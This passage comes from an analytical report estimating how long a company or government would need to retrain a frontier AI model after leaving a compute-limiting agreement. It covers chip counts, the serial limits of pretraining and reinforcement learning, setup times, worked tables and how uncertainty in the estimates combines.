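Adding chips to shorten a training run becomes wasteful long before the run reaches its minimum duration. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and found that utilization begins to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is far more than today's models need, but a party that left an agreement would want to finish sooner. The threshold is proportional to the square of the run's duration, so a run one-tenth as long reaches it with a hundredth of the computation.

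The relationship also gives the shortest efficient duration for a model of a given size:

**shortest efficient duration = 90 days × √(C / 2 × 10^28)**

| Training requirement (C) | Shortest efficient duration | Chips needed at u = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 days | 450,000 H100e |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 11 days | 790,000 H100e |
| 10^27 FLOP | 20 days | 1.4 million H100e |

Using more chips than this still shortens the run until the fixed delays dominate, after which more chips make no difference. If the links between chips are the bottleneck, utilization typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would finish the run in about a quarter of the time.

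Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their thresholds could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, which would make these durations wrong by a factor of three to ten. They assume batches of about 4 million tokens, and if batches of 40 million work well, the durations could be ten times shorter. They also assume 20 training tokens per parameter, but companies now use more, which means more steps and a longer run.

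Hardware has also changed since 2024. The H100s in the simulation had fast links only within groups of eight, while GB300s have them within groups of 72. If fast links connected all the H100s in a cluster, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and the shortest efficient run would be between four and five times shorter. Racks of 72 provide part of this gain. But a GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, and the links between Reflection's racks are no faster per chip than those in a standard H100 cluster, so communication between racks has fallen further behind computation.

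Fan and colleagues doubled the number of GB300 chips from 6,144 to 12,288 while keeping the batch size the same, and each chip retained 92% of its speed. This result is encouraging, and the test is the relevant one for finishing a fixed run sooner. But 12,288 GB300s are only about 28,000 H100e, and a party trying to rebuild a model in a week or two would use at least ten times as many.

### The serial limit in reinforcement learning

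Reinforcement learning also proceeds in sequence, because the model learns from its attempts and then makes new ones. A single attempt at a long programming task can take hours. More chips allow more attempts at once but do not make each attempt much faster.

Reflection reduced the waiting by letting the training chips keep working while attempts were still under way, so the weights could change several times during one attempt. But if the inference chips get too far ahead, the model learns from attempts by an outdated version of itself, so Reflection had to keep adjusting how many attempts it ran at once.

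Its main reinforcement learning campaign took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GB300s. Nothing suggests that this was the shortest possible time, and a developer repeating a known recipe could skip some of the adjustments. If pretraining takes 6 to 11 days and reinforcement learning takes another one to four weeks, the serial limit for a model of 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP is roughly two to five weeks. The 40 days in the first worked example is slightly above this range.

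### The largest sites

Pretraining works best in one place, so the size of the largest data centres matters as well as the total number of chips. In March 2026 the largest was Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It had about 690,000 H100e. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It estimates that by late November five sites were larger than New Carlisle had been in March. The last column assumes an operational stock of 35 million H100e.

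| Site | Main users | Computing power (H100e) | Share of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 4.2% |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 2.9% |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 2.3% |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 2.2% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 2.2% |

Even the largest site has only about a ninth of the 13 million H100e that the United States could reassign in the central case. A single run may not be able to use a whole site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that owners can divide a site between users and run many jobs there at once. It also says its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

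Site size would hardly matter for an American effort if training took 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because pretraining could efficiently use 450,000 to 790,000 H100e and several sites have about that many. Only Colossus 2 would be large enough at 10^27 FLOP, and no single site would be large enough above that.

Chinese sites are much smaller. Huawei's Horinger site has about 81,000 H100e, and Alibaba's site in Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January 2026. At 20% utilization, the Zhangbei site would take 67 days to perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The 2.3 million H100e that China could reassign in the central case would be more than enough to reach the 11-day efficient minimum, if they could all work together.

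### Using scattered chips

Most of the world's chips are outside the very large sites. In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database held an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. The rest was in smaller or unidentified data centres.

Those chips can still contribute to reinforcement learning, because most of the work is running the model. At its largest, Reflection's system had 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for inference, so 82% of the chips were generating attempts. An inference chip needs the latest weights from time to time and sends back mostly text. The 8-bit version of Beam is about 500 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can send to another site in 40 seconds, and the chips there can then pass it on to one another. Splitting the data in pretraining, by contrast, requires exchanging terabytes every few seconds.

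If reinforcement learning takes half of the computation, as it apparently did for Grok 4, only a little more than half of C has to be done on closely connected chips. If it takes about 5%, as it did for R1, nearly all of C has to be done on them.

Developers can also pretrain a model across several sites if the connections between them are good enough. *Data Centers 2026*, from the trade newsletter datacenterrichness, calls this a growing focus of the industry and gives Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus as examples. In 2025 Nvidia reported that a run on 3,072 chips kept about 96% of its speed when split between two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart.

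That test was small, but the traffic between two sites depends on model size and step length, and hardly at all on the number of chips. For a model with a trillion parameters and six-second steps, each site would need to receive about 2.7 terabits a second, which a single pair of modern optical fibres can carry. One-second steps would need six times as much.

In the formula, this changes the share of chips that can take part in pretraining. A party without such connections can use only its largest site, which is about 4% of N for the United States and well under 1% for China. The connections let it use nearly its whole reassignable share (s), minus a few percent for the distance. China would gain far more than the United States, because its largest known sites are too small to pretrain a frontier model quickly on their own.

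## The time needed before and after the main training run

Dividing FLOP by speed leaves out the time needed to prepare the chips before the main training run and finish the model after it. This extra time could be about two weeks for a developer that kept its staff, code and data ready, and about nine months for one that has to replace them. The main run takes roughly two to five weeks at 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the work before and after it could easily take longer than the run itself.

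| Step, in order | Overlap with other steps |
|---|---|
| Move customers off the chips | Can proceed site by site |
| Reconfigure the network and check the chips | Starts at each site once it is clear |
| Copy the training data to the site | Can run alongside the steps above |
| Restore the training software | Can run alongside the steps above |
| Small test runs | Can start on the first free chips |
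| Main run (pretraining) | Not part of setup time |
| Post-training | Needs the pretrained model, but engineers can rehearse on an older one |
| Evaluation | Can start on unfinished versions during post-training |

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. Most of it is reinforcement learning, which C and the serial limit already include, so setup time covers only the rest, such as fixing faults in the model's behaviour and preparing the final version.

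A party can start training before it has cleared all its chips of other work. Pretraining a model of 10^26 FLOP can efficiently use about 450,000 H100e, which one or two large sites could supply. Other sites could keep serving customers until reinforcement learning begins. Even an American effort with 13 million H100e would therefore be delayed mainly by the slowest step at its first few sites.

### Moving customers off

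A developer probably needs only hours to clear the chips that run its own service. It stops sending them new requests, waits for the current ones to finish and loads different software.

A company that rents its chips to outside customers may have to give notice before taking them back. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, rents computing power to Anthropic under agreements that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to the stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026). If SpaceX honoured that notice period, the wait alone would be longer than the time needed to train a model of 10^26 FLOP. SpaceX could instead cut Anthropic off and pay compensation, or the government could order it to do so, which would remove most of the delay.

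### The handover of Colossus 1

The rental to Anthropic is also the clearest example of one frontier developer handing a large cluster to another. It began with Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the data centre's computing power at 276,000 H100e, about three-fifths of what a 10^26 FLOP pretraining run could use efficiently.

Anthropic announced its compute agreement with SpaceX at its developer conference on 6 May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the company would get access to the whole site "within the month". No public source gives the date of first use. Based on Anthropic's promise, Epoch AI assumes the company was using the site by 1 June, 26 days after the announcement.

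SpaceX's filing suggests that the handover may have taken longer. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramps up. That would mean the handover took about eight weeks. However, the agreements also cover part of the newer Colossus 2, where Anthropic planned to expand throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Colossus 1 may therefore have been fully in use well before the end of June.

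Four to eight weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for this handover, not counting the negotiations before it. But conditions were unusually favourable. Both companies wanted the deal, and both already had teams that could run frontier models. Anthropic also had software for Nvidia chips, because it trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

SpaceX had little work to move, either. Its filing says it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. An internal memo in April had put xAI's utilization at only 11%. A Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald (2026) attributes this to spare computing power, while Tom's Hardware blames inefficiency and says that Meta and Google typically reach 40% or more. The 11% figure alone doesn't show which is right, since Reflection's Beam run averaged 13% of 16-bit peak speed with its chips mostly busy. Either way, SpaceX lost less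 by giving up the site than a company would by evicting paying customers.

The most important limitation is that Anthropic wanted the chips for inference, specifically to answer requests from Claude's subscribers (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference*, 2026). Small groups of chips can do this independently, so Anthropic could start using part of the site while engineers worked on the rest. A large pretraining run needs most of the chips to work together from the start.

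SpaceX's deal with Google allowed more time, at nearly four months. The companies signed it on 5 June, with capacity ramping up through September before the full fee starts in October, according to the filing quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*. The published terms do not show whether the delay was for new chips to arrive, for SpaceX to move its own work or for Google's engineers to get ready.

### Preparing the chips and the network

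Colossus 1 also shows what can go wrong when a company tries to train on the chips it has. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok. There were delays in the connections to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, the network equipment was ageing, and the site mixed different generations of chips, which xAI lists as H100s, H200s and GB200s.

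Overloaded equipment or unsuitable software is a more likely cause of the problem than the distance itself, since a signal crosses 10 miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while a training step takes a second or more. Engineers can fix both, but SpaceX preferred to rent the site out and train on the uniform chips at Colossus 2.

Training at Colossus 1 alone had worked better. The company was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips there in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's timeline. A party that returns to a site where it has trained before, without connecting it to other sites, can probably avoid most of the network problems.

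CoreWeave's installation times, which fell from about three months to weeks during 2025, give a rough upper limit on the time needed to prepare existing chips for training. CoreWeave was installing new chips, whereas reassigned chips already have power, cooling and some kind of network. If that network is good enough for training, a few weeks should be ample. If the party has to buy and install new switches and cables, three months is a better estimate, and a shortage of parts could add to that.

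Nvidia's Jensen Huang has given a much shorter time for Colossus 1, saying xAI built it in 19 days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Leases SpaceXAI's 220,000 NVIDIA GPU Colossus Cluster in Surprise Partnership*. This can't include construction, which began in April 2024, more than three months before the first chips were running. The 19 days may run from the hardware's arrival to the first training. In Epoch AI's timeline, the site grew from 25,000 to 100,000 H100e in 22 days that August, so a determined company could already connect many chips in about three weeks.

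Physical work at a running site can also take chips out of service. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 lost about a quarter of its computing power for at least a month in autumn 2025, while xAI replaced the cooling system and waited for a new power substation.

### Restoring data and software

Copying text takes little time. At about four bytes per token, 27 trillion tokens take up roughly 110 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can carry in two and a half hours. Images and video are far larger. Ten petabytes of them would take nine days on the same connection, but the party could copy them while still clearing the site.

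Restoring the software can take longer because training code is written for particular hardware. It specifies how to divide the model among the chips, when they exchange results and what happens when one fails. On the same chips and network, engineers might have it running in a few days. On a different type of chip, they may have to rewrite the parts that control arithmetic and communication, then find out why the new version is slow or gives slightly different results. A few weeks seems realistic for a team experienced with the chips, and several months for one that has never used them.

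### Small test runs

Engineers begin the test runs with single chips, because a faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without crashing. They then train a small model and compare its loss with records from the original project. Finally, they run the full-sized model long enough to check its speed and practise recovering from breakdowns.

A party with good records can test quickly, since it knows what the results should look like. But even careful testing misses some faults. Partway through training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers found that a single, rarely triggered bug was causing several seemingly unrelated problems. Reflection took more than two weeks of its pretraining run to fix the most common problems.

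Cutting the tests short saves less time than it seems to, because engineers then have to find the faults during the main run. Utilization (u) measured over a complete run already includes that lost time. Three days of tests might be enough for a familiar cluster, and about two weeks for one that engineers have just reconfigured.

### Finishing and evaluating the model

xAI's Grok 3 gives an idea of how long the final steps take. Elon Musk announced on 3 January 2025 that pretraining was complete, and the company released the model on 17 February, 45 days later. If one to four weeks of that went to reinforcement learning, 17 to 38 days remain for everything else, including work on the product.

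Reinforcement learning itself can be quick. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took about 12 days of computing on only 512 chips, while Reflection's main campaign took four weeks.

Older schedules were much longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and improving it before releasing it in March 2023. GPT-4 was OpenAI's first model of such ability, and the company was preparing it for public use. Developers now have automated tests and far more experience, so seven months is a poor guide to how long a party in a hurry would need.

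A rebuilt model only has to reach a stated level of capability. The party could reuse its old tests, many of which take hours or days, and it wouldn't need a website or billing system. The party might still want to check that the model follows instructions reliably, especially before giving it important work. One week is a plausible minimum for finishing and evaluating the model, and about three weeks would allow more time for problems.

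### When staff, code or data are missing

A small team may be enough if it has a working training system. In a conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, whereas hundreds had worked on GPT-4.5. But the small team would be using software that hundreds of colleagues had built and improved since GPT-4. If the party had deleted that software, the team would have to rebuild much of it first.

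A company can also keep training models after losing important people. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) names Manuel Kroiss, who led the pretraining team, among the last to leave. Two months later, SpaceX said in a filing that Grok 5 was in training. The company had kept its code, data and other engineers, so continuing was much easier than restarting would be for a team that dispersed years ago.

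xAI's own beginnings are closer to the hard case. It announced itself in July 2023 with experienced researchers but no model, and said that it took four months to develop Grok-1, which was well behind the frontier. It took 19 months to reach Grok 3, which was competitive with the best models of the time. This is history, and those months included a great deal of research and construction that a party rebuilding a known model could skip. Still, it suggests that a skilled new team can have a working system within months, and that making it as good as the leaders' takes longer.

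Deleted data could be as serious as deleted code. The party would have to collect and filter public text again, and might have to pay experts to write new practice tasks. It might also have to regenerate synthetic data with other models, which would add to C as well as to setup time.

Know-how can also disappear while the organisation survives. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads, around 1990 and later needed more of it. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that officials had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Problems with making Fogbank again delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year. Training software is easier to preserve because a full copy contains every instruction, but it does not record why engineers chose a setting or what they did when a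 run went wrong. The software may also fail on newer chips.

### When everything is ready

A party could avoid most of these delays by keeping the team together, storing the data at the right site and updating the code for each new chip. It could also practise with training runs smaller than 10^22 FLOP, which the draft by Scher and colleagues does not restrict. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about seven hours on 1,000 H100s running at 20% of their 8-bit peak speed. Runs of about this size are enough to check that the code still works, but they would not reveal faults that appear only on hundreds of thousands of chips.

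AI agents could shorten the engineering further. They can adapt code to new chips, read error logs and look for the cause of a breakdown at any hour. If an agreement allows existing models, the party would have plenty of these agents. They can't shorten a notice period or speed up the delivery of a switch, and they still have to wait for test runs to finish, although they might need fewer runs.

### Three estimates of setup time

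The numbers below are judgments based on the evidence above, and they leave out reinforcement learning.

| Days needed for | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing and preparing the first sites, with data and software | 4 | 28 | 150 |
| Test runs | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Finishing and evaluation | 7 | 20 | 60 |
| **Setup time** | **14** | **60** | **270** |

The short estimate assumes that a developer uses chips from its own service at a site where it has trained before. The team is still together and has rehearsed, and the code and data are already at the site. The developer accepts some risk of faults in the main run and tests only what the model can do.

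In the middle estimate, the developer has kept its staff, code and data, but the staff have been doing other work and the site has been serving customers. Those customers leave without a long notice period, and the network needs adjustment but no major new equipment. The 28 days are close to the fastest plausible time for the Colossus 1 handover. If engineering takes up half of the 40 days before the main run, and AI agents make it three times as fast, setup time falls from 60 to about 47 days.

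The long estimate assumes that the team has dispersed and the party has deleted its code and data, so the party has to recruit people who remember the methods, rewrite the software and collect the data again. A 90-day notice period for customers would fit within the first 150 days, so it would not add to the total. If nobody who knows the methods is willing to return, the party also has to repeat some of the research, and 270 days would be too short.

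## A worked estimate and its margin of error

A party with a few million H100e that has kept its methods, data and staff could probably rebuild a frontier model in five to six weeks with preparation, or about three months without it. If its team had dispersed and it had deleted its code and data, it would need about ten months. The computation takes a few days at most in each case, so even large errors in the chip count hardly change these estimates.

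### The calculation line by line

The table below assumes that a company can reassign 10% of the world's working chips, about what OpenAI or Google could do alone, and wants to rebuild a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Grok 4 took that much compute, which is also the top of the plausible range for a party that knows the methods. The first column of numbers uses the chip stock at the end of 2025, and the second uses the middle of the estimated range for the end of 2026.

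| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational stock (N) | 16 million H100e | 35 million H100e |
| Reassignable share (s) | 10% | 10% |
| Reassigned chips (N × s) | 1.6 million H100e | 3.5 million H100e |
| Peak speed of one H100 (P) | 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second | 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second |
| Utilization (u) | 20% | 20% |
| Combined real speed | 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP a second | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP a second |
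| Training requirement (C) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Computing time | 9.0 days | 4.1 days |
| Serial limit | 28 days | 28 days |
| Setup time (middle estimate) | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Reconstitution time (T)** | **88 days** | **88 days** |

The stock more than doubles between the two columns, and the computing time falls from nine days to four. T stays at 88 days because both computing times are well below the serial limit. The first worked example also came to 88 days, but computing took up 58 of those days.

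The square-root formula for the shortest efficient run gives a pretraining time of at least 14 days at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 6 days at 10^26. Reinforcement learning probably adds one to four weeks, and this estimate assumes two weeks. The serial limit is therefore 28 days for the larger model and 20 days for the smaller one.

Some estimates use the 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP a second and 40% utilization, which gives the same result. Epoch AI uses the exact 8-bit figure of 1,979 trillion operations a second, and rounding it to 2 × 10^15 changes the computing time by 1%.

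The next table gives the computing time alone for other numbers of chips.

| Reassigned chips | H100e | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the world's stock, end of 2025 | 1,600,000 | 1.8 days | 9.0 days |
| 10% of the world's stock, end of 2026 | 3,500,000 | 20 hours | 4.1 days |
| Largest single site, March 2026 | 700,000 | 4.1 days | 21 days |
| Largest single site, late November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 2.0 days | 9.8 days |
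| 1% of the world's stock, end of 2025 | 160,000 | 18 days | 90 days |
| 1% of the world's stock, end of 2026 | 350,000 | 8.3 days | 41 days |

The last two rows describe a party that has a tenth of the world's chips, as China does, and reassigns only a tenth of them. This is the only party in the table for which the larger model's computing time exceeds the serial limit at the end of 2026.

The chip counts go out of date quickly. Epoch AI published an estimate earlier in November that Colossus 2, now the largest site, had 1.1 million H100e. With that many, its computing times would be 2.6 and 13 days.

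A site may also provide less compute than expected from its chip count. Epoch AI notes that large data centres typically draw an average of 60 to 80% of their power capacity, partly because of idle time and maintenance. If a party could use only 70% of Colossus 2, it would need 14 days for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still half the serial limit.

### Estimates for different parties

The table below adds short, middle and long setup times of 14, 60 and 270 days to the length of the main run, which is the larger of the computing time and the serial limit. All figures are in days. The figures for the American and Chinese national efforts are based on the central estimates of what each government could reassign at the end of 2026.

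| Party | Chips (H100e) | Main run, 10^26 FLOP | T (short / middle / long) | Main run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | T (short / middle / long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national effort | 13 million | 20 | 34 / 80 / 290 | 28 | 42 / 88 / 298 |
| Company with 10% of the world's stock | 3.5 million | 20 | 34 / 80 / 290 | 28 | 42 / 88 / 298 |
| Chinese national effort | 2.3 million | 20 | 34 / 80 / 290 | 28 | 42 / 88 / 298 |
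| Colossus 2 alone | 1.475 million | 20 | 34 / 80 / 290 | 28 | 42 / 88 / 298 |
| A tenth of China's chips | 350,000 | 20 | 34 / 80 / 290 | 41 | 55 / 101 / 311 |
| Huawei's Horinger site alone | 81,000 | 36 | 50 / 96 / 306 | 179 | 193 / 239 / 449 |

The first four rows are identical, although the American effort has nine times as many chips as Colossus 2. A party needs about 145,000 H100e (0.4% of the world's stock) to finish the smaller model's computation within its serial limit, and about 520,000 (1.5%) for the larger one. The whole stock of 35 million could do the larger model's arithmetic in ten hours, but the main run would still take about 28 days because of the serial limit.

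For a party with a large stock of chips, setup time therefore matters most. Halving the middle estimate of setup time saves 30 days. Halving C from 5 × 10^26 FLOP saves four days, because the shortest efficient pretraining run then takes less time. Doubling the number of chips saves no time.

The table slightly overstates T for the largest parties, because they could pretrain in less than the efficient minimum time by accepting lower utilization. If utilization falls with the cube root of the number of chips, 3.5 million H100e would pretrain the larger model in about 6 days instead of 14, and 13 million would do it in under 3. T would then be 8 to 12 days shorter, though the two weeks of reinforcement learning would stay the same. This reduction is speculative because no published speed test comes close to that scale.

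The table slightly underestimates the time for smaller parties. It compares the total computing time with the total serial limit, but a party might be limited by chips during pretraining and then by long tasks during reinforcement learning. If pretraining takes 95% of the FLOP, the main run for the larger model takes about 53 days on a tenth of China's chips, instead of 41.

The Chinese national effort also depends on good connections between sites. Suppose it had to pretrain at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, with about 130,000 H100e, and could use its other chips only for reinforcement learning. Pretraining would take 56 days if it made up half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 106 days if it made up 95%. Even with the short setup time, T would rise from 42 days to between 84 and 134 days.

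### When the answer is in weeks and when it is in months

T is a matter of weeks only if the party has prepared. It needs both the short setup time and enough chips for the serial limit to determine the length of the run. A party that also kept the weights from the end of pretraining would need only about four weeks, two for setup and two for reinforcement learning.

With the middle setup time, T is between 2.5 and 3.5 months for every party in the table except the one that has only one medium-sized site and wants the larger model. That party would need about eight months, mostly for computation.

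With the long setup time, the estimate is about ten months, but this assumes that the party can recover the methods without much new research. If it has to repeat most of the research, C is about 10^28 FLOP, and the number of chips matters again. At 20% utilization, 3.5 million H100e would take 83 days to perform that much computation, while 350,000 would take more than two years. Experiments may reach only half that utilization, which would double both times. The party could do part of the research while rebuilding its team and software, but with 350,000 H100e it would still take years.

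### How the errors combine

The computing time comes from multiplying and dividing uncertain estimates. To gauge its uncertainty, suppose the stock could be wrong by a factor of 1.3, the share by a factor of 3, the training requirement by a factor of 5 and utilization by a factor of 1.5. "A factor of 3" means a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times it.

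Multiplying the four factors gives 29, but the computation would take 29 times as long as estimated only if all four inputs were wrong by their full factors in the direction that lengthens it. If the errors are independent, some will usually offset others, and the chance that all four reach those extremes together is about 1 in 160,000.

A better method uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. It assumes that each input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. The calculation has four steps:

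1. Take the natural logarithm of each factor.
2. Square each logarithm.
3. Add the squares and take the square root of the total.
4. Turn the result back into a factor by raising e (about 2.718) to that power.

| Input | Factor | Logarithm | Squared | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational stock (N) | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 2% |
| Reassignable share (s) | 3 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 30% |
| Training requirement (C) | 5 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 64% |
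| Utilization (u) | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 4% |
| **Computing time** | **7.4** | **2.01** | **4.03** | **100%** |

The computing time is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 7.4 either way. The last column gives each input's contribution to the variance, a measure of spread that can be summed across inputs when their errors are independent. Variance depends on the square of each error, so the largest errors account for most of it. Knowing C exactly would reduce the factor from 7.4 to 3.3, whereas an exact count of every working AI chip in the world would reduce it only to 7.3.

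For more complicated formulas, analysts run a simulation in which they draw a random value for each input from its distribution, calculate the result and repeat this many times. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes this method for its estimates of developers' chips, and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 90% interval. For a simple product of lognormal inputs, the four steps above give the same answer without a simulation.

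How this affects T depends on the party. A model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, near the middle of the central range, has a serial limit of about 23 days. A company with 3.5 million H100e would need 40 hours of computing, with a 90% interval from 5 hours to 12 days. The chance that the computation takes longer than the 23-day serial limit is under 2%, so the uncertainty in computing time makes almost no difference to this company's T.

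With 350,000 H100e, the central estimate of computing time is 17 days, and the interval runs from 2 days to 4 months. The chance of exceeding 23 days is about 40%. An error in C or s could therefore add months to this party's T but would probably add nothing to the larger company's.

### Whether the factors are reasonable

The factor of 1.3 for the stock seems about right. Epoch AI's interval for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 extends less than 20% either side of the central estimate. Its intervals for other companies' chips are often closer to 50%. If Nvidia has two-thirds of the computing power and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by about 21%. Allowing for the delay before installation raises this to about 24%, which leaves a little room within the factor of 1.3 for failed chips.

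Individual entries can be wrong by more than their authors expect. Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips, until Amazon disclosed a much lower number. But the correction changed the world total by less than 4%.

Even the largest disagreement about the stock changes this estimate by less than a day. The figures Liang reports imply 44 million working H100e in July 2026, about twice the estimate from sales. A company with a tenth of the stock could perform 10^26 FLOP in 16 hours on Liang's figures, or in a little over a day on the sales estimate.

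Old chips may be less useful than their peak speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), developers typically published the last frontier model trained on a leading chip 3.9 years after the chip's release. The H100 came out in 2022, so it is now older than that. Excluding the H100 and other Nvidia chips of its generation or older would cut the stock by about 5 million H100e, or 14%. The factor of 1.3 also covers this reduction.

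The chip count is less certain for a single country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. The trade gap with Malaysia could explain only about 100,000 of these. The central estimate is about a third of China's total, which suggests that the 10% share used here already includes smuggled chips. The upper end of the range would raise China's total by almost half. Raising the error factor for China's stock from 1.3 to 1.5 increases the error factor for the computing time only from 7.4 to 7.6.

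The estimate for a single site can be even more uncertain. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. The estimated power hardly changed (199 and 197 megawatts), but Epoch AI had revised its assessment of which chips the building contained. For a party with only this site, the revision would lengthen the computing time for 10^26 FLOP from 30 days to 55.

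A factor of 3 for the share is reasonable for China, where the estimates run from 2.5 to 11% around a central value of 7%. It is too wide for the United States, since three times 37% exceeds 100% of the world's chips. A factor of 2 fits the American range of 18 to 54% better and lowers the overall factor from 7.4 to 6.2.

The factor of 5 for C is the most important and the hardest to check. The plausible range for a party that knows the methods, 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is only about a factor of 3 either side of its middle, and using 3 for C would give an overall factor of 5.3. The factor of 5 also allows for a party whose methods are less efficient than the original developer's, and for outsiders who have misjudged the model's size. Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 models changed by a factor of 4.3, so an error of this size is plausible. A party estimating its own T could use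 a much smaller factor, because its engineers know how much compute the last run used.

### When errors are not independent

Errors in different inputs can have a common cause. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips relies on reports of the company's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025. Both figures come from the same news outlet, so a misunderstanding about what counts as spending could affect both. Epoch AI therefore assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always move together.

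A correlation between two errors would add one more term to the sum of squares in the calculation above, equal to twice the correlation multiplied by the two logarithms. The term is positive if the errors tend to push the computing time in the same direction and negative if they tend to cancel.

The most worrying combination is a high C with a low s. A government that has never directed a frontier project might need more computation than expected because its methods are poor, and might also struggle to take chips from their users. With a correlation of 0.5, the extra term is 2 × 0.5 × 1.61 × 1.10 = 1.77, which raises the sum from 4.03 to 5.80 and the overall factor from 7.4 to 11.

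Errors in s and u probably offset each other. A party that takes more chips than expected has to include older ones with slower links, spread across more places, so the average chip does less useful work. A correlation of −0.5 between s and u reduces the overall factor to 6.6. With both correlations, the factor is about 10.

Errors in C and u can also offset each other. An outsider who mistook a model like Reflection's Beam for a more conventional one of the same total size would overestimate both.

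Errors in N and s can cancel completely for a company whose chips Epoch AI estimates directly. For example, Epoch AI used OpenAI's power capacity to estimate that the company had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the world had more chips than Epoch AI thinks, OpenAI's share would be smaller, but its number of chips would be the same. For OpenAI, it is therefore better to replace N × s with the company's number of chips multiplied by the fraction it would reassign. The number of chips is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. If the fraction is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the overall uncertainty for OpenAI is a factor of 5.7.

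### Errors in the serial limit and setup time

The factor of 7.4 applies only to the computing time. For a party with many chips, the larger risks of error are in the serial limit and the setup time, and the estimated length of the shortest efficient pretraining run could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

If the true minimum for 5 × 10^26 FLOP were a tenth of the estimate and reinforcement learning took one week, the main run would take just over a week. With the short setup time, T would be about three weeks instead of six. If the minimum were three times the estimate and reinforcement learning took four weeks, the main run would take 71 days and T would be 85 days. The party could recover some of the added time by using its chips less efficiently.

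The three setup times of 14, 60 and 270 days describe different circumstances, so their average would not fit any of the three cases. Other parties could try to find out whether a party kept its team together, so it is more useful to choose the case first and then allow for error within it. If the middle estimate of 60 days could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, setup takes between 40 and 90 days. Adding two to five weeks for the main run gives a T of roughly two to four months.

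### Comparison with past training runs

The computing-time formula can be tested on training runs whose size, chips and duration are public, such as DeepSeek's pretraining of V3. The company reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

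At 20% utilization, 2,048 of these chips perform 8.2 × 10^17 FLOP a second and would finish the run in 46 days. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on all 2,048 chips, so the formula's estimate was 15% too low. The next table adds two other runs.

| Run | C (FLOP) | Chips | Formula | Actual | Actual ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800s | 46 days | 54 days | 1.2 |
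| Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 16,384 H100s | 67 days | 78 days | 1.2 |
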